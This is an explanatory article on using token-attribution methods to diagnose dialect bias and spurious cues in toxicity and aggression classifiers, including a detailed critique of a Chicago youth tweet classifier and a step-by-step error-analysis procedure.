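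An analyst can separate spurious cues from misread ones by asking whether the word is ever a good reason for the label. "Ass" can be part of a real insult, so a classifier needs to learn when it is used that way. A spelling such as "dnt" is never a reason to call a post toxic. Spurious cues can also be ordinary words that readers easily dismiss as noise in the explanation. Stop words, the function words found in almost any text, mattered in a classifier of tweets by Chicago youth.

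### Missed cues and split words

A cue that the classifier missed is easy to overlook in the token scores. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "this song slaps" as neutral and "slaps" has a score near zero. Only someone who knows that "slaps" is praise will see that the score is too low. A strongly negative score would instead point to a misread cue, since the classifier may have taken "slaps" to mean hitting.

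A low leave-one-out score can also mean that another word has the same effect, as with "sick" and "ass". Substitution helps here too. If "this song is excellent" gets a positive label, the classifier can recognise the opinion, but not in the original wording.

Classifiers may miss some cues because they receive many slang words and dialect spellings in pieces. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for choosing the pieces, starts with single bytes, which for English are mostly single characters. It finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which may be one token, while "doin" is split into "do" and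 "in".

A tokenizer that splits "finna" might also split "talmbout" ("talking about") into "tal", "mb" and "out". The classifier then has to learn from few examples what the pieces mean together, and "out" already has associations from its ordinary use. The exact pieces vary between tokenizers, depending partly on the text used to build the vocabulary. In Wegmann and colleagues' examples, "lmao" was a single token in a vocabulary built from tweets, but was split into "l", "ma" and "o" in vocabularies built from Wikipedia or medical abstracts.

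How a word is split into tokens depends on the pre-tokenizer, a set of rules that cuts the text into word-like chunks before any merging. No token can cross the boundary between two chunks. "Y'all" was one token when the rules cut only at spaces, two with the rules of the language model Llama 3, and three with those of GPT-2.

To find out how much such choices matter, Wegmann and colleagues trained a separate BERT model, with 110 million adjustable numbers, for each tokenizer. They tested the models on four tasks about meaning: one on sentiment, one on whether two questions are duplicates, and two on inference. Each task came in its original form, with simulated typos, and with simulated features of five dialects, including African American English (AAE). Some of the average scores were:

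| Tokenizer | Original | Typos | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 rules, 32,000 tokens | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| No pre-tokenizer | 73.4 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| Only 500 tokens | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Vocabulary from tweets | 81.1 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| Vocabulary from Wikipedia | 80.7 | 68.3 | 79.3 |

The pre-tokenizer made the largest difference. Building the vocabulary from tweets instead of Wikipedia made almost no difference, even on the dialect versions. A tiny vocabulary, which splits nearly every word, did best on typos.

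Wegmann and colleagues also used five tasks that depend on the form of a text: recognising whether two texts have the same author, where the author changes, what type of text it is, which errors a learner made, and which dialect the text is in. Larger vocabularies helped on these tasks. The average score rose from 58.7 with a vocabulary of 500 tokens to 63.6 with 64,000.

With the best tokenizer on the meaning tasks, simulated dialect lowered scores by only 2 points, compared with about 13 for typos. So a split word doesn't by itself show that the classifier missed it. But the simulation mostly changed grammar, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", so it is weak evidence about respellings such as "talmbout". Also, none of the tasks involved toxicity.

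Yang (2026) found in *The Dialect Tax* that AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average than rewrites of the same tweets in Standard American English. Yang then gave nine language models reasoning problems split into single characters, which removed the tokenizer's usual splits. The accuracy gap between the two dialects grew in five models and shrank in four. The test is imperfect because the models had learned from ordinary tokens, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from what a model learned rather than how the tokenizer splits the text.

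### Grammar without a token

Only some features of AAE grammar are marked by a word of their own. The examples below follow those in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), except the missing verb ending, which follows the annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024).

| AAE | Standard American English | What an explanation can highlight |
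|---|---|---|
| I be at the office | I am usually at the office | "be" |
| I been knowing that | I have known that for a long time | "been" |
| They walking too fast | They are walking too fast | Nothing: the verb "are" is absent |
| He eat | He eats | Only "eat": the ending is absent |
| We asked did he want to go | We asked whether he wanted to go | "did", but not the changed word order |

Suppose a classifier gives a text a toxicity score of 0.40 if "she" comes directly before "a", and 0.10 otherwise. It scores "she a nurse" at 0.40 and "she is a nurse" at 0.10, so the missing verb accounts for the entire 0.30 difference. But a token-level explanation of "she a nurse" cannot assign that 0.30 to "is", which is not in the text. Leave-one-out gives 0.30 each to "she" and "a", because removing either one breaks up the pair, and zero to "nurse". Shapley values give "she" and "a" 0.15 each.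 An analyst who saw "she" highlighted might suspect a bias against women.

The cause is visible in the standard version. Deleting "is" from "she is a nurse" raises the toxicity by 0.30, so "is" has a leave-one-out score of −0.30. This works only if the method deletes the word, because a mask token in its place would keep "she" and "a" apart, and "is" would score zero.

Real classifiers don't follow such a simple rule, and the effect of a missing verb could spread over many tokens in amounts too small to notice. Evidence from other languages also suggests that token scores find distinctive words more easily than grammar. In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) applied leave-one-out to classifiers that identify dialects of Mandarin, Italian and Low Saxon (a group of dialects in Germany and the Netherlands). In the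 Low Saxon dialect of Eastphalia, the pronouns "mik" and "dik" were among the top-scoring words about half the times they appeared.

Verb endings gave a mixed result. In one group of Low Saxon dialects, words with the typical plural ending "-en" were among the top-scoring words 19% of the time. In the other group, words with the typical ending "-et" were among them only 1% of the time. Xie and colleagues suspect that "-et" is a poor clue because many words that aren't present-tense verbs also end that way. They say their method may not yet be good at identifying features of syntax.

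### Swear words against grammar

Harris and colleagues studied whether word choice or grammar does more to make classifiers label AAE as hateful or offensive. They trained one BERT classifier on the 2017 Davidson data and another on 50,487 tweets from the Founta data. They then ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model had given an AAE score of at least 0.9.

For word choice, they used software to replace swear words with milder words of similar meaning, which worked for about 6,000 tweets. The classifiers labelled these tweets before and after the change:

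| Classifier and label | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hate | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Rewording greatly reduced the number of tweets labeled harmful, but both classifiers still gave more than half of the reworded tweets a harmful label. With each classifier's two harmful labels combined, the share fell from 98.6% to 66.0% for Davidson and from 95.7% to 56.5% for Founta.

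Some of the remaining labels may be due to the replacements themselves. In a hand check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The software also turned "ass" into "butt", including in a tweet about a stranger who "knew about her ass". In that AAE construction, "her ass" means little more than "her", so the replacement keeps the misreading the experiment was meant to remove. The Davidson classifier changed its label for this tweet from offensive to normal, but both classifiers kept their harmful labels when "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt". In a few cases the label got worse, with the Founta classifier moving 217 tweets from abusive to hate.

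For grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases in four categories and searched the 50,000 tweets for them. The share of tweets labelled offensive or abusive hardly varied:

| Tweets containing | Number | Offensive (Davidson) | Abusive (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs, such as "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspectual markers, such as "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
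| Preverbal markers, such as "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Syntactic patterns, such as "don't never" | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| All tweets | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |

Swear words clearly mattered more than AAE grammar in this experiment, but the grammar test was weaker. The swear-word test compared each tweet with a reworded version of itself. The grammar test compared AAE tweets that matched the grammar lists with a larger set of AAE tweets, many of which probably contained AAE grammar that the lists did not cover. If the classifiers penalised AAE grammar in general, both groups would have high rates and the difference could still be small. The search also required a word or phrase to match, so it couldn't find a missing verb. Harris and colleagues call for direct comparisons with the equivalent standard grammar.

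### Paired rewrites

A paired rewrite can measure the effect of a grammatical feature even when no token marks it. The analyst writes two versions of a text that differ only in that feature, such as "they walking too fast" and "they are walking too fast", and runs the classifier on both. The difference in output measures the feature's effect in that sentence. Averaging the differences over many pairs shows whether the effect is general.

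The analyst should record both scores and labels. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reports that toxicity models gave much higher scores to tweets with AAE expressions, but that there was less bias at a suggested threshold of 0.55. A grammatical feature could likewise raise many scores without changing many labels. It would then matter mainly for posts near the threshold.

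Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 large language models with paired rewrites. To measure toxicity and anger labels, he wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in a standard version and an AAE version with the same content. On average, the models labeled the AAE versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often and angry 15.3 points more often. Eighteen models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 labeled them angry more often, though the anger gap was statistically significant in only nine.

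This is evidence that grammar can matter when the content stays the same, contrary to what Harris and colleagues' lists suggest. But the models were different, the messages were all confrontational, and Törnberg drew on nine features together, including missing verbs, habitual *be*, "ain't" and the spelling "-in'". Most of the gap could come from "ain't", which a token score can highlight, or from missing verbs, which have no token to score. Changing one feature at a time would separate these explanations.

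Combinations of dialect features need to be tested separately. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared sentences of 10 to 15 words that contained one AAE feature with sentences that contained at least three. The study measured how strongly language models associated the text with old stereotypes of African Americans, on a scale where zero means no difference from standard text. RoBERTa's average score was 0.034 with one feature and 0.103 with at least three. The study also reports that AAE features evoke stereotypes in isolation. It measured associations with adjectives such as "lazy", so the results don't show that a toxicity classifier would react the same way.

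A control is also useful, since a classifier might react to any unusual text. Yang compared AAE versions of reasoning problems with versions that had random character errors and with translations into other languages. The AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, and the others lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23. For a missing "is", a suitable control might drop another small word that AAE speakers would keep.

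The main weakness of paired rewrites is that someone has to write them, and some features are hard to change alone. For example, the standard equivalent of "I been knowing that" needs a different verb form and an added phrase. Software can insert features by rule, but the result may not be what speakers would write. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a finding that rule-based changes lowered performance on reasoning tests considerably less than human-written AAE rewrites did. A small effect in rule-generated pairs may therefore understate the problem.

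### Cases that fit more than one pattern

A single post can use a word in two senses, as in "been sick all week but this beat is sick". The standard LIME software deletes every occurrence of a word together. If a sentiment classifier reads both uses correctly, the first lowers the sentiment score and the second raises it, so the word's combined token score may be close to zero. The classifier then seems to have missed the cue, although it made no mistake. Scoring each occurrence separately avoids this. But if the classifier takes both uses to mean illness, removing one may barely change the sentiment score because the other remains, so the analyst needs to remove them one at a time and then together.

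Sarcasm can look like a misread cue. A sentiment classifier may label "Great, another parking ticket" as positive and give "great" a high score. The substitution test can distinguish the two, because replacing "sick" with "excellent" should fix an error on "sick beat", but replacing "great" with "wonderful" leaves both the sarcasm and the error in place. The writer uses "great" in its usual sense but reverses the whole statement. A reader recognizes the reversal by knowing that people don't enjoy parking tickets, a fact that no single token expresses. If the writer had added "#sarcasm" and the classifier had ignored it, the hashtag would be a missed cue.

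The hardest case is a cue that is right for one community and wrong for another. "Mammy" means "mother" in some dialects and is also the name of a racist caricature of Black women. Aloraini and colleagues found that its slang senses, mainly the caricature, made up 50% of uses in their older corpus but 8% in tweets. The rest of the post often makes the meaning clear, and a classifier that still treats "mammy" as hateful is then wrong. The n-word is more difficult because, as Harris and colleagues note, its meaning depends on whether the speaker is Black. The same short post can be friendly from one author and abusive from another. A classifier given only the text must assign both posts the same label and the same token scores, so the scores cannot show which post it mislabeled.

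## A full diagnosis: aggression in tweets by Chicago youth

*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an unusually complete diagnosis of the Chicago classifier that relied on stop words. The researchers found the problem with leave-one-out, tested it, asked experts which words mattered, and trained a new classifier to rely on those words. They also published enough figures for readers to work out how much of the improvement came from the experts' help.

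### The classifier and the cost of a false alarm

Violence outreach workers in Chicago read young people's posts to find conflicts they can calm before someone gets hurt. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong et al., 2018) describes a classifier built to help them filter the posts by sorting tweets into aggression, loss and other. Loss matters because grief can turn into anger. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow et al., 2018) reports that aggressive tweets became more common in the two days after tweets about loss.

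The labelled data consist of 4,936 tweets written or retweeted by Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago gang member who died in 2014, by the people she communicated with most, and by similar users. Social work researchers labelled the tweets and consulted local young people about the language. They put 329 tweets in the aggression class, 734 in loss and 3,873 in other. The aggression class includes insults, bragging and challenges to authority as well as threats.

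The classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN) that responds to single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It also receives "context features" that summarise the author's recent tweets and past exchanges with anyone the tweet mentions. Its word embeddings come from about a million unlabelled tweets by people in the same social network. Chang and colleagues also tried embeddings from 1.1 million tweets in African American English (AAE), but these did worse than random starting values. They concluded that these young people's language is more specific than AAE in general.

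The classifier found 46.4% of the aggression tweets, and only 38.3% of the tweets it flagged were labelled aggression. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the other tweets. Because those tweets outnumber the aggression tweets by fourteen to one, even that low rate produced more false alarms than correct flags.

A false alarm could do serious harm if it reached the police. Zhong and colleagues warn that it might criminalise young Black and Latino people, whom the justice system already treats too readily as criminals. The Intercept (2020) reported that the company Dataminr helped police look for possible gang members on Twitter, and that police gang databases hold the names of thousands of young people whom nobody ever accused of a crime. Even liking a photo on Facebook can become evidence in a trial, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Young People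 Make Threats on Social Media, Do They Mean It?*

Chang and colleagues planned to let violence prevention organisations decide whether to involve the police. Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, co-wrote both classifier studies. The Berkman Klein Center's *Trump wants to “detect mass shooters before they strike.” It won’t work* (2019) reports that he was not comfortable with the use of such tools for prevention until developers had dealt with their bias.

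### Two stop words with high scores

Zhong and colleagues reproduced the CNN and computed leave-one-out scores for the 419 tweets that it labelled as aggression. To score a token, they replaced it with the placeholder for an unknown word. They then read the two highest-scoring tokens in each tweet. As they expected, many of these were curse words or words such as "dead". But "a" and "on" also came up often: "a" ranked first in 15 tweets and second in 32, and "on" ranked first in 24 and second in 51.

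The two words ranked first in 39 of the 419 tweets, or 9.3%. Zhong and colleagues report that the classifier relied on stop words in more than 10% of cases, so they must also be counting some tweets where these words ranked second, or other stop words such as "into" and "of". They don't say how many of the 419 tweets contain each word. Ranking first in 24 tweets would be striking if "on" occurred in 50 tweets, but much less so if it occurred in 300.

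They also state that these words do not indicate aggression, which is doubtful for "on". One of the aggression tweets that Chang and colleagues print is about "smokin on" a dead member of a rival gang. Complex (2020) traces this phrase to drill, a style of rap from Chicago, where it was a taunt about dead rivals before it became popular slang for getting high. "On" can also introduce an oath. In Chicago, "on foe nem" means swearing on one's friends, according to The Root's *From ATL to NYC*.

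Because the CNN responds to pairs of words, it may have learned "smokin on" as a cue. Masking "on" would then break the pair, so "on" would get a high score for being half of a meaningful phrase. An analyst could check this by listing the words that come just before "on" in the tweets where it scored highly. If most of them were "smokin", the classifier would be using a real taunt, though it might still misclassify tweets where the phrase only meant getting high.

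### Checking the highlight

Leave-one-out scores can be unstable, and an unstable score is poor evidence of what the classifier relied on. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question and recomputed the scores until few words were left. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed just one other word.

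Zhong and colleagues therefore dropped the lowest-scoring word from each of the 419 tweets and recomputed the scores. The highest-scoring word stayed first in 379 tweets and fell to second in 33, so the ranking was fairly stable. But they removed only one word per tweet, and Feng and colleagues found that some problems appear only after several removals.

The next test added words instead of masking them. If "on" pushes the classifier towards aggression, inserting it into other tweets should sometimes change their label. Zhong and colleagues inserted the word into every labelled tweet, at the position a language model rated most natural. They kept the 800 tweets with the most natural insertions and counted how many flipped from non-aggression to aggression. The flip rate was about 5% for "on", compared with 3% for "a".

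This test is closer to the real concern than the leave-one-out scores are, because each flip is a potential false alarm caused by one small word. But the inserted word could also make a tweet sound odd, and that oddness might cause the flip. To check, Zhong and colleagues mixed 18 altered tweets with 18 real ones and asked experts to tell them apart. The experts got 25 of the 36 right. Random guessing would get at least 25 right less than 2% of the time, although Zhong and colleagues call the result only slightly better than guessing. The experts also rated only 7 of the altered tweets as natural, compared with 14 of the real ones.

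The paper's appendix has better evidence against the oddness explanation, from the same test with other words. Averaged over several training runs, inserting "do" flipped 0.4 of the 800 tweets, "out" flipped 3.6 and "in" flipped 7.56, while "a" flipped 26.56 and "on" flipped 36.00. Any of these insertions could make a tweet awkward, so the much higher counts for "a" and "on" probably reflect something the classifier learned about those words. The test doesn't settle the question about "smokin on", because the language model may sometimes have placed "on" right after "smokin".

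Zhong and colleagues suspected, with good reason, that the classifier had many more spurious cues than "a" and "on", so simply deleting those two words from the data might not fix it. To choose words for the insertion test, they had trained a logistic regression classifier on the same labels and listed about 300 words with positive weights for aggression. "Saturday" had a weight of 4.6, slightly more than "glock", a type of pistol. The spellings "dnt", "wid" and "frm" also had positive weights.

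Each training set contained only about 210 aggression tweets, so a word could easily get a high weight by chance. The weights show which words were associated with the label in the data, but the CNN may not have learned the same associations. Zhong and colleagues did not insert "dnt", "wid" or "frm", so the effect of these spellings on the CNN is unknown.

### Training on the experts' reasons

To find out which words should matter, Zhong and colleagues asked domain experts to mark rationales in the aggression tweets. A rationale was the smallest set of words whose removal would stop the expert from seeing the tweet as aggressive. The researchers told the experts to leave out words with little meaning and gave "on" as an example, so the rationales can't show whether "on" ever mattered to the experts, even in a phrase like "smokin on".

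Experts found rationales in 274 of the 329 tweets. Zhong and colleagues then defined the *rationale rank*, which measures how close a classifier comes to using the same words. A token's rank is the number of tokens in the tweet with a higher leave-one-out score, and the rationale rank is the lowest rank among the marked words:

rationale rank = min over marked words i of rank(i)

Suppose the top three scores in a tweet are 0.30 for "on", 0.25 for "snitch" and 0.10 for "kill", and an expert marked "snitch" and "kill". Counting from 0, their ranks are 1 and 2, so the rationale rank is 1. It would be 0 if either marked word had the highest score.

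For the repair, they replaced the CNN with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a tweet in order and produces a list of numbers hᵢ at each token. An attention weight A(i) sets how much each token's numbers contribute to the final decision:

αᵢ = tanh(v · hᵢ)

A(i) = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

Here v is a list of numbers that the network learns. Training normally adjusts the attention weights only to get the labels right. Zhong and colleagues added a target, A\*, which divides all the attention equally among the d marked words. A\*(i) is 1/d for a marked word and 0 for any other. The training process then minimises

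L = L_label + 4 × Σᵢ A\*(i) ln[A\*(i) / A(i)]

where L_label is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attention is from the target, and runs over the marked words only.

If a tweet has ten tokens, two of them marked, and every token gets 0.10 of the attention, the sum is ln(0.50/0.10), or 1.61. Moving attention to the marked tokens lowers the sum, but the tanh function keeps αᵢ between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than about 7.4 times the attention of another. At that limit, each marked token gets 0.32 of the attention, the other eight share 0.35, and the sum is 0.43.

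A classifier that attends to a marked word can still use the words around it. The numbers it computes at "kill", for example, also carry information about earlier words, possibly including "on". The new classifier could therefore meet much of the attention target and still respond to stop words, so the later tests matter.

### How much the repair helped

Zhong and colleagues also trained a plain LSTM without rationales, which separates the effect of the rationales from that of replacing the CNN. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

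| Classifier | Macro F1 | Aggression F1 | Average rationale rank | Tweets with rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN | 69.4 | 41.3 | 1.42 | 54% |
| Plain LSTM | 68.0 | 38.4 | 1.73 | 50% |
| LSTM with rationales | 69.8 | 43.0 | 0.86 | 69% |

The original and repaired classifiers have almost the same macro F1 when five networks vote by majority, and the single networks averaged 68.2 in both cases. The rationale rank improved much more, and the whole improvement came from the rationales, since the plain LSTM did worse than the CNN. The rank is also a fair test of the training method, because Zhong and colleagues trained the attention weights but computed the ranks with leave-one-out.

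A good rationale rank is still weak evidence about false alarms. Experts marked rationales only in tweets labelled aggression, so the measure covers only tweets that the classifier flagged correctly. For example, an older linear classifier, which Blevins and colleagues built in 2016, gave a marked word the top score in 60% of these tweets, a higher share than the CNN. Yet inserting "on" changed its prediction for 121 of the 800 tweets.

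The insertion test gives a more mixed picture of the repair:

| Inserted word | Original CNN | Plain LSTM | LSTM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 26.56 | 16.16 | 13.52 |
| "on" | 36.00 | 40.28 | 23.16 |
| "da" | 8.52 | 21.52 | 12.40 |
| "into" | 21.68 | 26.92 | 10.28 |
| "of" | 19.20 | 13.20 | 11.40 |
| "that" | 7.52 | 13.12 | 8.96 |
| Total flips in 4,800 insertions | 119.48 | 131.20 | 79.72 |

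For "a", switching to an LSTM removed 10.40 flips and the rationales removed only another 2.64, for a total reduction of 13.04. For "on", the switch slightly increased the number of flips, and the rationales then removed 17.12. Across the six words, adding the rationales cut flips by 39% compared with the plain LSTM, leaving 33% fewer than with the original classifier.

The repaired classifier did worse than the original on "da" and "that". "Da" is the only dialect spelling of the six, a form of "the" that matches an AAE pronunciation. In the appendix, flips also rose from 6.84 to 12.76 for "u" and from 2.96 to 8.00 for "yea". The plain LSTM did even worse on all four words, so the change of architecture caused the increase and the rationales partly reversed it. Compared with the plain LSTM, the rationales reduced flips for all 18 words and symbols that Zhong and colleagues inserted.

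This consistency is good evidence that training on rationales helps. But the abstract's claim that the new models "drastically reduce bias" is too strong for a one-third drop in flips that leaves "da" worse than before. Some of the drop might also come from a general change in how readily the classifier flags tweets, because a classifier that rarely predicts aggression has fewer chances to flip. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many tweets the repaired version flagged, or its false positive rate on harmless tweets. Training on rationales is only one of several repairs that an explanation can guide.

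### Missing context and disputed labels

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that marking key words oversimplifies the experts' reasoning. They describe a post about people who keep demanding that an imprisoned friend go free but never send him any money. The experts saw aggression in the accusation of hypocrisy, which the post's rude words, "goof" and "ass", don't convey. Experts could judge the role of outside context for 181 of the aggression tweets, and they needed it for 107 of them, drawing on sources such as news reports, earlier posts and online dictionaries.

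The classifier's context features let it give the same words different labels when different people post them. Leave-one-out scores for tokens don't cover these features. Zhong and colleagues separately checked one of them, which summarizes past exchanges between a tweet's author and the people mentioned. Its contribution to the logit was 1.61 higher, on average, for tweets that experts considered aggressive because of a mention or retweet than for those they did not. That difference multiplies the odds of an aggression label by about five. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses the feature much as experts do. However, the classifier could also flag a harmless tweet partly because of whom its author talks to, and no highlighted word would reveal this.

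While marking rationales, the experts also came to doubt that 39 of the 329 aggression tweets (12%) were aggressive. Annotators had agreed closely when they first labeled the tweets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 for aggression (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), so high agreement did not guarantee that the experts would still accept a label later. One difficult post cursed the state and the police drug unit but also had a sad emoji, and someone close to the author had just been arrested. The experts decided that the post was mainly about loss.

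Knowing the people involved can change a label in either direction. In related Chicago data, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) found that recognising someone in a picture was the most common reason community experts and student annotators disagreed. It also reports that students took a raised middle finger as disrespectful, while the experts considered it neutral.

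Zhong and colleagues kept the disputed labels in their experiments to compare their results with earlier ones. A classifier that left those 39 tweets unflagged would therefore score lower, even though it might be right. With this much doubt about the labels, the difference between macro F1 scores of 69.4 and 69.8 means little.

### Slang in a second classifier

In *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*, Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023) studied the related task of finding people affected by gang violence who might need counselling or other support. Their positive examples were tweets linked to Barnes or Lamanta Reese, a Chicago teenager killed in 2017, and tweets by people who often mentioned either of them. Their negative examples were about 48,000 random tweets from the Chicago area.

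They removed stop words before training, so their classifiers could not rely on "a" or "on". Slang terms, emojis and parts of speech were then among the most important features of one classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Unlike a token score, a feature's importance in a random forest describes its role across the whole dataset and doesn't show which label the feature favoured.

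To see whether the classifier relied on AAE, Murthy and colleagues sorted its 7,500 most important words into groups of 150 and counted how often each group appeared in the 1.1 million tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model associated with African American neighbourhoods. The more important groups appeared more often. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the classifier may be biased and that developers should investigate further before anyone uses it.

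The pattern could arise simply because common words can help to classify more tweets than rare words can. Important words would then tend to be common in almost any collection of English tweets. The two most frequent examples that Murthy and colleagues give, "lol" and "like", are hardly specific to AAE. Repeating the count on tweets associated with white neighbourhoods would show whether the link is stronger for AAE, but they did not make that comparison or measure error rates by dialect.

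The training data are a stronger reason for concern. Murthy and colleagues counted every tweet by the selected users as a positive example, whatever it was about, and compared these users with random people in Chicago. A classifier can do well on such data by learning how one group of friends writes. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in style may come from the users' background, which does not imply any contact with gang violence.

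## From single highlights to a systematic error

Zhong and colleagues counted how often "on" was the top-scoring word in tweets that their classifier flagged. They did not do the same for unflagged tweets, so their figures can't show whether "on" distinguished the flagged tweets. An analyst who wants to make a claim about a whole class of posts, such as harmless posts in African American English (AAE), needs both counts and then has to test the claim.

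### The procedure

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, propose a way to find spurious cues by collecting token scores over many texts. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, set out rules for analysing errors of any kind. Applied to dialect, the two approaches combine into six steps:

1. Choose the slice, which is the set of posts that the claim will cover, such as harmless AAE posts. Set half of them aside for step 6.
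2. Compute token scores for every remaining post, using one method and one output, such as the toxicity score.
3. Rank the tokens over the slice. For each token, count the posts that contain it and the posts where it is among the three highest-scoring tokens.
4. Make these counts separately for errors and for correct predictions.
5. State a hypothesis that somebody else could check, such as "the spelling 'dnt' raises the toxicity score of harmless AAE posts".
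6. Change the text of the posts set aside in step 1, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

The choice of slice affects every later count. Ghimire selected 10,000 AAE tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model had scored above 80%. Davidson and colleagues applied a similar cut-off to each user's average. Selecting single tweets fills the slice with words the dialect model recognises, while selecting users also brings in their tweets with fewer such words. Neither method provides the toxicity labels needed to identify false positives.

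Step 2 specifies one output because some tools explain whichever label the classifier chose. A positive score would then mean "more toxic" in a flagged post and "less toxic" in an unflagged one.

The hypothesis in step 5 has to be precise. When Wu and colleagues gave experts the same published description of an error type and asked them to find the matching errors, the experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. People would probably disagree at least as much about which errors match "the classifier fails on slang", but a list of slang words would give everyone the same group.

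### Comparing errors with correct predictions

Suppose an analyst has 100 harmless AAE posts that a classifier flagged (false positives) and 100 that it left alone (true negatives). These invented counts show three tokens:

| Token | False positives containing it | False positives with it in the top three | True negatives containing it | True negatives with it in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
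| "lol" | 52 | 40 | 50 | 38 |
| "dnt" | 25 | 22 | 24 | 4 |
| "finna" | 30 | 5 | 12 | 2 |

"Lol" is in the top three tokens for 40 of the errors and 38 of the true negatives, a difference that chance could easily produce. An analyst who looked only at the errors would miss this and blame "lol". "Dnt" is in the top three for 22 errors and 4 true negatives, a gap much too large to put down to chance. "Finna" is more common in the flagged posts but rarely scores high, so it may just accompany whatever caused the flags.

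Ranking tokens can hide how much their effects differ. Every post has a top-ranked token, even if that token raises the toxicity score by only 0.01, so the analyst should also compare the attribution scores.

Similar counts don't fully rule out "lol" as a cause of errors either. Suppose it adds 0.15 to the toxicity score of every post that contains it, and the threshold is 0.50. A post that would otherwise score 0.40 rises to 0.55 and gets flagged, while a post at 0.20 rises to 0.35 and does not. "Lol" could rank high in the explanations for both posts, yet removing it would correct the error on the first. The counts of 40 and 38 show only that "lol" does little to explain why the classifier flagged some AAE posts and not others. If AAE writers used "lol" more than other people, it could still explain part of the gap between dialects. Comparing AAE posts with harmless posts in Standard American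 English would help check this.

Wu and colleagues show how a list of errors can mislead. They studied a program that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of the ten experts in their user study suspected that other names or numbers of the right type distracted it, such as when a question asked for a person and the paragraph mentioned several. The program made 192 errors that fitted this idea, 5.7% of the total. But it got 79% of answers exactly right when such distractors were present, compared with 68% overall, so their presence was a poor predictor of errors.

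### The sign, size and spread of the scores

Step 3 also requires deciding what counts as a high score, which depends on sign as well as size. *Explaining News Bias Detection* applies SHAP to two classifiers that detect biased wording in news sentences. In one classifier's false positives, the words with the largest scores by magnitude included "said", "tuesday" and "could", but their scores were negative. These words made a "biased" label less likely, so they can't explain the errors. To find the causes of false positives, an analyst should rank tokens by how much they raise the classifier's score and ignore those that lower it.

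The same classifier had larger SHAP scores, on average, in false positives than in true positives, but the other classifier showed the opposite pattern. Together they give mixed evidence on whether strong scores can accompany wrong answers. The comparison uses only 37 false positives from the first classifier and 12 from the second. Sentence length could also affect it, because SHAP divides a fixed total among the words, so each word in a short sentence tends to get a larger score.

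The word "illegal" had an average score of 0.14 in the first classifier's false positives and 0.35 in its true positives. A list drawn only from errors would make the word look like a mistaken cue, although the classifier relied on it more when flagging posts correctly. Comparing false positives with true positives shows whether a cue also supports correct flags, while comparing false positives with true negatives shows what separates the harmless posts the classifier flags from those it doesn't.

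Another problem is that the study calculates false positive rates from the sentences it selected for SHAP analysis, and a sample chosen for explanation can't be used to estimate error rates. It reports rates of 15.6% (37 of 237 sentences) and 5.7% (12 of 212). The published precision and recall imply that the test set had 441 unbiased sentences, so the actual rates are about 8.4% (37 of 441) and 2.7% (12 of 441).

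Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a toxicity classifier trained on 20,000 comments from news websites. They report that SHAP concentrated attribution on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread it over more of the text. A top-three count suits concentrated attributions but discards much of the information in spread-out ones, so counts from the two methods aren't comparable.

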